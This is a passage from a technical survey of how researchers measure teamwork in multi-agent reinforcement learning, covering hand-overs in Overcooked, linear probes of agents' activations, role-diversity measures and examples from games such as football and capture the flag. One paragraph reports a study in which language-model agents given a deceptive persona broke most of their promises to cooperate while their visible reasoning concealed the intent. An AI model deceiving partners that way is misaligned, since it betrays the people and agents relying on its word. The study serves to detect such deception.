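In some games, dependence leaves a physical trail that a researcher can follow directly. Biswas and colleagues describe actions in Overcooked with STRIPS, a planning language that lists what must be true before an action and what the action makes true or false. They call two actions interdependent if one agent's action creates a condition that another agent's later action needs:

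effects added by the giver's action ⊆ conditions needed for the receiver's action

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. When one cook puts an onion on a counter, the condition "onion on counter" becomes true. The other cook can pick up the onion only if that condition holds, so the two actions form a hand-over.

The researchers call the useful hand-overs in the earlier comparison of two kitchens "constructive". In a constructive hand-over, the object must end up where the goal requires. The giver must also not get it back unchanged, and the receiver must not have already held it in the same state. Two cooks who pass an onion back and forth therefore depend on each other, but their hand-overs are not constructive.

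A common cause cannot create a false hand-over, because the same object has to pass from one agent to the other. But a hand-over does not prove that either agent was paying attention to its partner. For example, one cook may always leave onions on the counter, where the other always collects them.

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained with four methods designed for cooking with unfamiliar partners: COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. In the kitchen where cooperation is optional, they paired each agent with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter between them. Over 50 runs, the COLE agent averaged 0.60 constructive hand-overs, compared with 4.43 when both cooks followed the passing strategy. The COLE agent ignored 89% of the scripted cook's offers, and the MEP agent ignored 76%. The HSP and FCP agents ignored all of them and earned no reward.

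The researchers then recruited 36 students to cook with the agents. The table shows average results in the optional kitchen.

| Agent | Reward | Constructive hand-overs | Other hand-overs | Human offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 6.29 | 70% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 82% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 2.13 | 81% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 98% |

COLE's teams made the most constructive hand-overs, but they also cooked the most. For every 20 points of reward, COLE's teams made 0.50 constructive hand-overs and FCP's made 0.86, so FCP's teams, which scored lowest, relied most on hand-overs for the reward they earned.

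In the kitchen that requires cooperation, all four kinds of team made about one constructive hand-over for every five points. This rate follows from the rules, since a soup is worth 20 points and takes four items from across the counter, three onions and a dish.

Agents also ignored 37% to 41% of human offers in the required kitchen, where passing is the only way to cook. Many of those offers were probably surplus, such as an onion put down while the pots were full. The measure counts an object as an offer if the partner could use it, whatever the player's reason for putting it down. The percentages for the optional kitchen may therefore overstate how often agents turned down real help, though they are much higher than those for the required kitchen.

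### Dependence without benefit, and teamwork without dependence

More dependence does not necessarily mean better teamwork. When COLE agents were teamed with humans, the teams made more than three unproductive hand-overs for each constructive one. Biswas and colleagues retrained agents from three of the methods with a bonus for constructive hand-overs. Constructive hand-overs increased, but the reward from cooking stayed about the same. The bonus may still have prepared the agents for partners who need help.

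Dependence can also harm a team. If two hunters copy each other's turns, they may both leave the same escape route open, while hunters that chose independently would sometimes block both routes. The copying pair would still score higher on a measure of dependence. Even a real advantage can come from something other than coordination. Atif and colleagues found that a shared rule for breaking ties produced behaviour that looked like coordination.

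The opposite mistake is to overlook agents that work together through the environment. Suppose one hunter blocks an exit, the prey turns back, and the second hunter catches it. The second hunter reacted only to the prey, so action coupling can be zero. A test that replaces the first hunter with a pendulum would also miss this teamwork, because the pendulum would not block the exit. Counting hand-overs would miss it too, because there are none.

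A researcher could test for this by replaying the same moment with the first hunter moved away from the exit. If the team catches the prey less often, that hunter's position mattered. To find out whether the hunter went to the exit because of where its partner was, the researcher would have to move the partner and replay the moments before the hunter reached the exit. If the first hunter heads for the exit only when its partner is close enough to catch the prey, it is adjusting to its partner, even though the partner responds only to the prey.

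## Reading what agents track about their teammates

If a hunter heads for an exit only when its partner is close enough to catch the prey, it must have some information about where the partner is. Researchers can look for that information inside the agent's neural network. At each step, the network turns what the agent observes into a long list of numbers called activations. If a simple formula can use these numbers to determine, for example, whether a teammate has the ball, the network contains that information in an accessible form.

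### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact about the game from an agent's activations. The researcher records the activations during many games and uses the game's own records to label each moment, for example "yes" if the teammate was holding the flag and "no" otherwise. The probe then learns a weight w for each activation h, and a constant b, that best separate the two kinds of moment:

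score = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + … + b

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose an agent has two activations and the probe has learned weights of 3 and −1 and a constant of −1. Activations of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, so the probe's output is "yes". Activations of 0.1 and 0.6 give a probability of 0.21, so the output is "no". Neither training nor using the probe changes the agent.

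Researchers keep the probe simple because a larger classifier could learn to calculate who is closest to the ball from the players' positions, even if the agent had never done so. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up, so if it can identify that player, the agent's network must have already done most of the calculation.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure for rare facts. If a teammate is on the ground 10% of the time, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "yes" moments and "no" moments, which gives this probe 50%. Another common measure, AUC, is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" moment than to a random "no" moment. Guessing also gives an AUC of 50%.

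### What a probe's score has to beat

The researcher should test the probe on games that are not in its training data. Two moments a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so if one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe can do well by matching the second to the first.

A second comparison uses a classifier trained on the agent's raw observations. Some facts are obvious from the input, so finding them in the activations is little evidence of what the agent has learned. If a classifier trained on the activations scores higher, the network has made the fact easier to extract or has retained it from earlier observations.

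A network with random weights can make facts easier for a probe to read, because it mixes its inputs in many ways and may retain traces of recent ones. Running the same probe on an untrained network measures this effect. Suppose a probe scores 65% on raw observations, 80% on an untrained network and 85% on the trained agent. Training then accounts for only 5 of the 20 points gained over raw observations.

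Two further checks come from work on single agents. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains a control probe on shuffled targets to show what error to expect when there is no information to read. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports ten tasks in which probes had seemed more accurate than they were because the agent's own play kept returning to a narrow range of situations. Testing the probes on random play revealed this.

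### Flags before teammates

In their 2018 capture-the-flag study, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and applied each to five points in time, from past to future. This gave 200 features, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?" They trained the probes on 4.5 million game situations and tested them on separate matches. They also ran them on an untrained network.

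The probes detected whether both flags were lying outside their bases with an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for probes of an agent trained by ordinary self-play. During training, information about the agent's own base became readable first, then information about the opponents' base and flag pickups, and later information about tagging and the teammate's situation.

This order may mean that the agents learned to play for themselves before they learned to keep track of a partner. It may also just mean that teammates are harder to track, since the game shows the status of the flags on screen but a teammate is often out of sight.

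Jaderberg and colleagues also found a single unit that was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag and inactive otherwise. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games one was enough. They counted a unit if one cut-off on its activation classified more than 97% of moments correctly over 100 matches against scripted opponents. That standard is easier to meet for rare events. If a teammate held the flag only 2% of the time, always answering "no" would be right 98% of the time.

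The unit might respond to the screen display rather than to the teammate. In a team of two, an agent that can see that the opponents' flag has been taken, and is not carrying it, can work out that its teammate has it. The researchers traced which parts of the image most affected a similar unit, which signalled that an opponent was holding a flag. In one example, these were first the opponents and then, once the carrier had been tagged, the on-screen information.

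### What humanoid footballers keep and lose

Liu and colleagues extended this method to their humanoid footballers in 2021, using 500,000 moments from 512 matches. They compared a linear probe on the agent's memory with one on its raw observations. The second probe received five consecutive observations so that it also had information about movement. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the features.

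| Feature | Raw observations | Agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Teammate is closest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Opponent is closest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Teammate is within 2 metres of the ball | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Teammate is in its own half | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Teammate is on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Opponent is on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 |

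The network made it much easier to read whether the teammate was closest to the ball, which a player needs to know to divide the work. Being closest also determined which of the two earned the training reward for running at the ball. The network made it harder to read whether the teammate had fallen, which Liu and colleagues suggest may matter less for the agent's behaviour.

The score for the closest player improved by 0.22 for the teammate, but also by 0.18 for opponents, so most of the gain is not specific to teammates. The score for fallen players dropped by 0.08 for the teammate and 0.17 for opponents. The network therefore lost less of this information about the teammate than about opponents.

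The study did not include an untrained network for comparison. This matters most for identifying the player closest to the ball, because that requires comparing distances, which a linear probe cannot calculate from raw coordinates. A probe might score higher on almost any network that combines the coordinates nonlinearly than on the coordinates themselves, even if the network is untrained.

Liu and colleagues also split the data by moment rather than by match. They used about two-thirds of all the moments, which were 0.03 seconds apart, so most test moments had a near-copy in the training data. A linear probe has limited capacity to memorise matches, so this may have inflated its score only slightly, but splitting by match would have settled the question.

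The researchers then trained probes to predict future events from the agent's current memory. Across five agents from one population, with Elo ratings from 800 to 1,250, the probes predicted better from the stronger agents' memories. The same was true across the best three agents from each of four training methods.

This does not necessarily mean that stronger agents anticipated more. Their matches may have been easier to predict, perhaps because the players fell over less often. The averages also cover every feature, not just those about teammates. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies how language models write stories, adds that a probe may be able to read information about the future only because that information is useful for the present. For example, a player's memory of the ball's speed and direction helps it run to the ball now and also helps a probe predict a goal.

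### A teammate's target

A teammate's intentions are harder to track than its position, because the agent cannot observe them. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents track these intentions in a game where three agents try to cover three landmarks without colliding. The agents had no memory and saw only their own movement and the positions of the landmarks and other agents. Over 4,000 episodes, the researchers trained probes to predict where each agent would end up.

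The probes predicted another agent's final landmark from the first hidden layer of an agent's network with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Predictions from the raw observations or the second hidden layer were less accurate. The researchers suggest that the second layer is used more for choosing the agent's own action.

Guessing may be too low a baseline. Probes could also decode the agent's own target from the hidden layers, usually more accurately than its teammates' targets. If the three agents always ended at different landmarks, a probe could use the agent's own target to rule out one landmark for each teammate and be right 50% of the time. The agents sometimes ended at the same landmark, so the true figure would be lower, but a classifier given only the agent's own target would still be a fairer baseline. Probing an untrained network would also have been a useful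 comparison, because the first layer might have made the positions easier to use even without training.

Matiisen and colleagues did avoid a more serious mistake. Their first agents favoured particular landmarks, and in one training run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three. A probe could predict agent 3's target almost perfectly by always giving the same answer, even if the other agents had no information about it. The researchers therefore ran the main test on agents trained in a shuffled order, which prevented fixed preferences.

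They also paired the original agents with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks. When the partners left landmark 3 free for agent 3, the team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes. When the partners left landmark 2 free instead, the team succeeded in 2%. Agent 3 evidently could not adjust to partners that took its usual landmark, even though its own target was easy to predict. Training in a shuffled order largely removed this weakness.

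### A partner's ability

Agents may also learn how good a partner is at different jobs. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to cook in Overcooked alongside partners that varied in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, so knowing the partner's strengths could help. Nothing in the training rewarded the agent for predicting those strengths.

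The researchers then paired the agents with 46 partners in five kitchens and trained probes to read each partner's speed from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they improved as the agent spent time with its partner. They did best on agents that had trained with many partners and could direct them, worse on agents that had trained with only one, and worst on agents that had trained with many partners but could not direct them.

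The agents trained with one partner serve as a control. They had no reason to learn about differences between partners, but their memories still contained some information about a partner's speed, probably because a fast partner leaves visible effects in the kitchen. Only the main agents' accuracy beyond that of the control is evidence that they learned to track ability.

The agents' behaviour supports this interpretation. They tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster, including partners whose speeds had not appeared in training. In another test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to the other job. The agent's memory also shifted towards the pattern it usually had with that kind of partner.

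It is less clear that the memory represents ability itself. An agent might follow a simpler rule, such as leaving its partner on a job as long as the work is getting done. It would then need to remember only recent progress, and a probe could use that to estimate the partner's speed.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could not see their partner. These agents knew only their own position, the direction they faced and what they held. They averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for similar agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The scores suggest that blind agents can adapt to a partner through its effects on their own work, though a higher score alone does not show what they remembered.

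### When designers build the tracking in

Other researchers train part of the network to represent teammates. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a separate network learns to predict intentions in Overcooked, such as going to pick up an onion, using labels from the game. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) reserves part of an agent's internal model for its teammate's behaviour and trains it to predict the teammate's next action. A successful probe is less informative for such agents, because they were trained to represent this information.

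Without such training, agents sometimes fail to retain information that seems valuable. *SkyNet* (2026) tested card-playing agents on 44,179 decisions from 150 games, using probes to estimate the total of an opponent's hidden cards. R² is the share of the variation in that total that a probe explains, where zero is no better than always guessing the average. R² was no higher than zero for the ordinary agent and reached 0.168, which is still low, for an agent with additional training objectives. The test covered only an opponent's hidden cards, but the same could happen with a teammate's.

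A linear probe can miss information that the network holds in a more complicated form. Liu and colleagues checked for this by replacing the linear probe with a small neural network. Accuracy in predicting whether the teammate was closest to the ball rose only from 0.84 to 0.85, so the linear probe had missed little.

### Probing language-model agents

A language model's prompt serves as its raw observations and often states the relevant facts in words. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) therefore compares probes on a model's activations with a classifier that receives only facts from the prompt, such as the agent's persona, both players' actions and how often each has defected. The paper also tests on whole games held out from training.

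In this game, players send messages before deciding whether to cooperate or defect. Agents with a deceptive persona broke 83% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1% for a neutral persona. The game sometimes changes an agent's chosen action at random, so the researchers could compare moments when the persona and final action were the same but the intentions differed. The agent's activations differed between sincere and insincere promises, even though its private reasoning did not reveal the plan to lie.

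This is information about the agent's own intention just before it acts, so it does not show that the agent was tracking its partner. It could still help evaluate a team, because a message that promises help would count as cooperative in an ordinary tally of behaviour whether or not the agent intended to help.

*ToM2Vec* (2026) trains a language-model agent to form internal representations of what its partner is thinking, using the partner's reasoning during training but not afterwards. The agent could also do this with other partner models, including one stronger than the training partner. Like the results from the purpose-built networks for Overcooked, this shows that agents can learn to represent their partners when trained to, but not that they do so without that training.

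### When information is present but unused

The main objection to probes is that an agent may hold information without using it. For example, a probe may find a teammate's position in a football agent's network simply because the position was part of the input, even though the agent always kicks straight ahead.

A preliminary check is whether the agent's actions depend on its memory at all. In the prediction game from their 2025 study, Tessera and colleagues found that the mutual information between memory and actions was low compared with its maximum of 8, and that it rose when agents had to work out the cycles of unfamiliar partners. Low mutual information suggests that the agent makes little use of its memory, but the measure does not identify which facts the agent uses when the value is high.

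A stronger test changes the representation and watches what the agent does. Moving a teammate in the agent's view changes the input, whereas this test leaves the input alone and edits the activations. One method adds a push along the probe's direction, where w is the list of probe weights, |w| is its length and α sets the strength:

new activations = h + α × w / |w|

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses this formula on a model that predicts board game moves, to test whether changing the represented position changes the predicted moves.

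Another method removes whatever the activations contain along a direction d of length 1:

new activations = h − (h · d) × d

Here h · d means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. If h is (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then h · d is 2, and the new activations are (0.8, −0.6). Their component along d is 0, so a probe that uses only that component can't detect the removed information.

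*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* applied this method to two language models playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers found the direction that separated a partner's messages about mutual benefit from those that put the partner first. They balanced the examples so that the partner's latest action could not explain the difference. When they removed this direction at every decision, the agents switched between actions more often than in matching games without the edit.

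Letting the game continue after each edit was important because one changed action alters everything the two agents see afterwards. The result shows that the models' behaviour depended on this part of their activations. But the experiment measured how steadily an agent played, not how well the pair cooperated.

*Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) introduces agents that make this kind of test easier. Each agent's network has to estimate a set of named facts, or concepts, and base its actions on them. A researcher can then overwrite one concept, such as a teammate's position, and measure the change in the team's return. If the return falls from 10 to 4, for example, the team relied on that concept, but if it stays at 10, the agents can play equally well without it.

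*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that such interventions can show when a team has learned to coordinate, which facts about other agents drive the coordination, and which agents are lazy, leaving the work to others. Grupen and colleagues found that agents built for these interventions performed as well as ordinary ones. However, the method works only on agents built this way, and an ordinary agent trained in the same game may rely on different information.

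The studies of ordinary game-playing agents did not edit the representations they had found.

| Study | Tested on separate games | Compared with raw observations | Compared with an untrained network | Edited the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues, capture the flag | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues, humanoid football | No | Yes | No | No |
| Matiisen and colleagues, landmarks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
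| Mon-Williams and colleagues, Overcooked | Yes | No | No | No |

Mon-Williams and colleagues proposed a related experiment. A researcher would start an agent with its memory from the end of an earlier episode, then test whether it adapts faster to the same partner than an agent with an empty memory. It would also be useful to give the agent a memory of a different partner. If it then assigned the wrong job at first, that would indicate that the stored information guides its decisions.

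In football, a researcher could take a moment when the teammate is on the left and edit the agent's activations so that a probe places the teammate on the right. If the agent now kicks to the right, it probably uses the teammate's position to choose where to pass. Any disturbance might spoil a kick, so the researcher should check that an equally large edit in a random direction does not have the same effect. The researcher should also check other probes, such as those for the ball and the opponents, because the edit might change their outputs too.

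## Measuring whether agents take different roles

An agent that knows where its teammate is can leave one job to the teammate and do another. Researchers look for this kind of split, but they use the word "role" for three different things. The first is a fixed job that one agent keeps for the whole match, such as goalkeeper. The second is a job that passes between agents as play changes, such as going for the ball. The division-of-labour statistic in humanoid football counts this second kind of split, no matter which player takes the ball. The third is a difference in style that doesn't affect the match, such as which way a player turns after a kick. Many measures of difference can give the same score in all three cases.

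### Sorting agents into groups

Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, sorted robots into groups that behave alike and measured how evenly the team spreads over the groups. If p is the share of the team in each group:

social entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Four identical robots have an entropy of 0 bits, and four different ones have 2 bits. A team with one forward, one goalkeeper and two midfielders has 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

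Balch used the measure on simulated football teams of four robots that learned by playing a fixed opponent. Each robot could go to the ball, get behind it or drop back, and its choice depended only on whether it was behind the ball. In ten teams, each robot received a reward for its own goals and a penalty if it was nearest the ball when the team conceded. All of these robots became forwards, and their teams lost by an average of six goals to four. In another ten teams, every robot shared the reward for a goal and the penalty for conceding one. Each of these teams ended up with one forward, and the other three robots were split between goalkeepers and midfielders. These teams won by an average of six goals to four.

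Specialised roles therefore came with better results. But no robot chose its behaviour by looking at a teammate, because it could respond only to the ball. The robots had adjusted to each other during training and then kept to fixed roles.

Grouping works poorly when thousands of policies are possible, because every agent differs slightly from the others and the entropy is always at its maximum. Balch's hierarchic version measures how much each pair of agents differs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and groups agents that differ by no more than a threshold h. It then adds up the entropy over all thresholds:

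hierarchic social entropy = ∫₀¹ H(h) dh

Suppose robots A and B differ by 0.1, and C differs from both by 0.4. The robots form three groups at thresholds below 0.1 (1.585 bits), two groups from 0.1 to 0.4 (0.918 bits) and one group above 0.4 (0 bits). The total is 0.1 × 1.585 + 0.3 × 0.918 = 0.43. If C differed from the others by only 0.2, the total would be 0.25.

### Comparing policies in the same situation

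Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compare what different agents would do if they were in the same position. Their measure, SND, is the average distance between two agents' policies:

distance(i, j) = average over observations o of W(policy of i given o, policy of j given o)

SND = average distance over all pairs of agents

W is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves of equal width, it is the distance between their centres. Unlike Kullback-Leibler divergence, it does not rise just because both agents act less randomly, so it is easier to compare across stages of training.

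SND and hierarchic social entropy can change differently as a team grows. In a navigation task where every agent had its own goal, increasing the team from two agents to eight barely changed SND, from 1.51 to 1.43, but raised the entropy from 1.51 to 5.21. When the agents shared two goals between them, the same increase in team size lowered SND from 1.49 to 0.81, because more of the agents were alike, while the entropy rose to 1.91.

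Fixed roles can also inflate SND. Bettini and colleagues use only observations from play, but they test every agent's policy on all of them, including those that only a teammate encountered. A goalkeeper that never leaves its goal may have learned nothing about attacking, so its response to a forward's observations could be arbitrary. Some of the measured distance between their policies would then come from situations the goalkeeper never faces.

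### Roles over a stretch of play

Two footballers who pass the ball back and forth do different things at any given moment, since one kicks while the other receives, but over a minute they do the same job. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, use this example to argue that a role should cover a period of time. They propose three measures:

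- Action diversity averages each agent's action probabilities over a window of time and compares the averages: D(average of a‖average of b) + D(average of b‖average of a).
- Trajectory diversity uses the overlap between the areas two agents can see. A small overlap means that the agents have gone to different places.
- Contribution diversity compares the agents' value estimates, or predictions of future reward: |v_a − v_b| / largest v in the team. Estimates of 8 and 6 give 0.25.

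The value estimates depend on how the training algorithm divides the team's reward, so contribution diversity does not directly measure what each agent added.

Hu and colleagues tracked action diversity through a StarCraft battle of four marines against three enemies. It was high while the marines looked for good positions, fell when they all fired at the same enemy, and rose again when the enemy broke up their formation. Concentrating fire is a team tactic, so low diversity can be a sign of either teamwork or a lack of it.

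### Two agents, two jobs

Suppose two football agents can each attack or defend. In one team the roles are fixed, so agent A attacks with probability 0.9 and agent B with probability 0.1, whatever happens. In the other team the roles swap depending on who is closer to the ball. Both agents attack with probability 0.9 when closer than their teammate and 0.1 otherwise, and each is closer half the time. In both teams, exactly one agent attacks 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

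| Measure | Fixed jobs | Jobs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| Social entropy, grouping agents by policy | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Policy distance in the same situation (gap in the probability of attacking) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Action diversity over a long match | 3.52 nats | 0 nats |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence at one moment, each agent with its own view | 1.76 nats | 1.76 nats |

Three of the four measures are zero for the team whose members take account of each other and positive for the team whose members don't. The last measure is the same for both teams because it includes differences in what the agents see. Action diversity would also be 3.52 nats for the second team if it were measured over a window short enough for one agent to stay closer to the ball throughout.

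The first team would get the same numbers if the two actions were turning left and turning right after a kick, even though its agents would then differ only in style.

### Looking for roles inside the network

*Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (Pais, 2026, ICML workshop) tests whether the way agents receive reward affects the roles they take. One of the test games is Tribal Village, a grid world where 48 agents forage, build and compete for resources. All the agents use the same network, and they receive either individual rewards or the team's average reward.

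The study has two diagnostics. The first, EffRank/n, estimates in how many independent directions the agents' average activations spread out, and divides by the number of agents n:

EffRank/n = exp(−Σ s × ln(s)) / n

Here s is the relative strength of each direction, and the strengths add up to 1. For five agents, EffRank/n is 3/5 = 0.6 if they spread equally in three directions and 1/5 = 0.2 if they spread in only one. The second diagnostic, D_act, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between agents' action probabilities, with each agent using its own observation, as in the last row of the example.

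An earlier abstract of *Feedback Attribution Determines Representation Geometry* reported that, averaged over three training runs, a probe could read agents' roles from their activations with individual rewards but could barely do so with team-averaged reward. This large effect did not appear in the full paper, which used more competent agents.

| Tribal Village result | Individual reward | Team-averaged reward |
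|---|---|---|
| Abstract: EffRank/n | 0.22 | Less than half as much |
| Abstract: D_act | 0.12 | 0 |
| Abstract: accuracy of role probe | 92% | 37% |
| Full paper: EffRank/n | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Full paper: D_act | 3.83 | 4.11 |
| Full paper: accuracy of probe for high or low contribution | 82% | 87% |

Poor training might explain the earlier result. A D_act of zero means that all the agents had the same action probabilities despite their different observations. A policy that ignores its observations would produce the same value. In the full paper, both kinds of team won 84.4% of their 64 evaluation matches.

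Pais also trained teams of five units in SMACv2, where each unit's type is random, with three training runs per condition. A probe identified the type with 73% accuracy under individual reward and 75% under shared reward, compared with 33% for guessing. When the agents could not observe their own type, accuracy fell to 49% under both rewards. Most of the probe's accuracy above chance therefore came from a label that the game supplied, and the choice of reward made little difference.

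EffRank/n stayed between 0.29 and 0.31 in all four conditions, so it did not reflect the loss of information about unit types. D_act was higher with individual rewards than with shared reward (1.23 versus 1.07 when agents knew their type, and 1.13 versus 0.98 when they didn't). Win rates were also higher, and Pais concludes that the reward affected behaviour more than it affected the agents' internal representations. This conclusion is uncertain because each condition had only three runs, and both gaps in D_act were smaller than the standard deviation among the runs with shared reward.

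### Whether a job rotates

An average over the match does not show when agents switch roles. If two agents each guard the goal half the time, they may swap whenever the ball changes sides, or one may guard it for the whole first half and the other for the whole second half.

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in a game where agents repeatedly compete for one prize. An agent that reaches the prize alone gets the full reward. If several arrive together, each gets a small reward, and if everyone arrives together, nobody gets anything. The agents are self-interested, but as a group they would do best by taking turns.

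To measure turn-taking, the researchers slide a window along the record of results. The window covers as many episodes as there are agents. In one of the stricter of their six measures, the score for each window is:

score = agents with exactly one solo win / total arrivals at the prize

The final score is the average over all windows. If agents A and B win in the order A, B, A, B, A, B, every window of two episodes scores 1. If they win in the order A, A, A, B, B, B, only the middle window scores 1 and the other four score 0, so the average is 0.2. Each agent wins half the episodes in both cases. If a coin toss decided every winner, the average would be about 0.5.

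Papadopoulos and colleagues trained agents with a simple learning method and compared them with agents that moved at random. The ratio of the lowest total payoff to the highest, a common measure of fairness, often exceeded 0.9 for the trained agents. But the trained agents did worse than the random ones on all six measures of turn-taking. In one version with three agents, they scored 0.112 on the measure above, while the random agents scored 0.323.

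Agents could score high without responding to each other, by counting episodes and following a fixed rota. A team that works well together can also score low. Football players who swap roles when the ball moves do so at irregular times, and a team may do better by keeping its best goalkeeper in goal.

### When different roles help

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, define the gain from diversity as the difference between the best possible reward when agents may divide their effort differently and the best when they must all divide it in the same way:

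heterogeneity gain = R(different) − R(identical)

Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between guarding the left and right sides of a goal. A side's safety score is the largest effort either agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If the agents guard different sides, both sides score 1 and the team's reward is 1. If the agents must behave identically, their best option is to split their effort evenly for a reward of 0.5, so the gain from taking different roles is 0.5.

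The gain from specializing disappears if a side's safety is the average effort of the two agents, because specialists then score 0.5 as well. It also disappears if only the safer side counts, because both agents can put all their effort into the same side and score 1. Diversity helps when one agent's full effort achieves more than two half-efforts and the team needs both jobs done.

Amir and colleagues found that the gain disappeared in learning experiments, including football and tag, when agents had rich enough observations. Agents with identical networks could then behave differently because each saw different things.

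The 2023 study by Bettini and colleagues shows both possibilities. In one task, two robots joined by a rod had to pass through a wall with one large gap and one small gap. One robot was bigger than the other, but neither could observe its size. Robots with the same policy never got through, while robots with separate policies learned which gap to take. In another task, the robots were the same size but the rod carried an off-centre weight. Robots with the same policy could work out which end they were on from how they moved, and they earned as much reward as robots with separate policies. But when the researchers added noise to the observations, the performance of the robots with the same policy fell further.

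Teams can do worse when their agents behave too differently. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained football teams while holding SND at a chosen level. In two-a-side games without kicking, teams did best with an SND of 0.2 and worse with 0.1 or 0.5. When teammates had identical policies, both often chased the ball. Teams with no limit on diversity became very diverse, and in five-a-side games with kicking they failed to learn the task. The researchers suggest that these agents could not share common skills such as dribbling.

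In the five-a-side teams with controlled diversity, one player became a goalkeeper, although the reward included nothing specific to goalkeeping. The training method required the players to differ, but it did not require a goalkeeper. Bettini and colleagues argue that a team with identical policies cannot develop one. Such a team could not give one player the job permanently, but it could still keep someone near the goal if the players shared a rule that whoever is nearest their own goal stays back.

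The best diverse team won 50.6% of 10,000 matches against the best team with identical policies, and had more possession of the ball. Matches could end without a goal, so the other team may have won less than 49.4%. With so many matches, the comparison between these two teams is precise, but the researchers trained only three teams of each kind, so another pair might compare differently.

### Roles in human teams

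For *What Makes a Good Team?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019) collected 96 million matches of Honor of Kings, a five-a-side battle game, and based most of their analysis on the 54 million ranked ones. Each player chooses a character of one of five types: warrior, mage, marksman, assassin or support. Among teams whose total ranks matched their opponents', those with more of these types won more often.

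| Line-up | Different types | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One mage, two supports, two marksmen | 3 | 53.6% |
| One of each type | 5 | 52.6% |
| One mage, one support, one marksman, two warriors | 4 | 52.0% |
| One assassin, one mage, one marksman, two warriors | 4 | 48.5% |
| Five assassins | 1 | 17.4% |
| One mage, four supports | 2 | 8.3% |

Both the number of types and the exact mix evidently matter. The best line-up has only three types, and two line-ups with four types differ by 3.5 percentage points.

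This is weaker evidence about roles that agents learn for themselves, because the game's designers made the characters to complement each other. Players also chose their own characters. Those who pick what the team lacks may be more cooperative in other ways, while those who join a team of five assassins may not be trying to win. Matching teams by rank does not remove these differences. A balanced team can also have a drawback, since a player may have to give up a favourite role to fill a gap. Kim, Keegan and colleagues (2015) examined this dilemma with data from 3.36 million League of Legends players.

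### Difference that training did not create

Agents can differ before they have learned anything. Balch also trained robots to collect coloured objects and sort them into bins. The robots started with random policies, so the teams were most diverse before training. Afterwards, the more diverse teams tended to collect fewer objects, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between diversity and performance.

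Balch suggests that diversity is less useful for collecting objects than for football because one robot can collect objects alone. Another possible explanation is that some robots hadn't finished learning. The teams with shared reward were the most diverse and did worst, perhaps because a robot learns little from a reward that a teammate earned. These teams may therefore have kept more of their initial randomness. Measuring diversity before and after training would help test this, as would checking whether the robots still differ in the situations they meet most often.

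Researchers can also test whether a role is part of teamwork by moving a player and replaying the moment, as in the test with the two hunters. If a teammate covers the goal only when the researcher moves the goalkeeper upfield, and the team concedes less often as a result, the players are adjusting to each other. If nobody moves, the team has a goalkeeper, but the other players don't respond to what the goalkeeper does.

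## Dividing credit for a win among teammates

Agents can take different roles without all of them contributing to the result. If a forward wins every match alone while the goalkeeper never touches the ball, the team's success is not evidence of teamwork. A shared reward hides this because both players receive the same amount.

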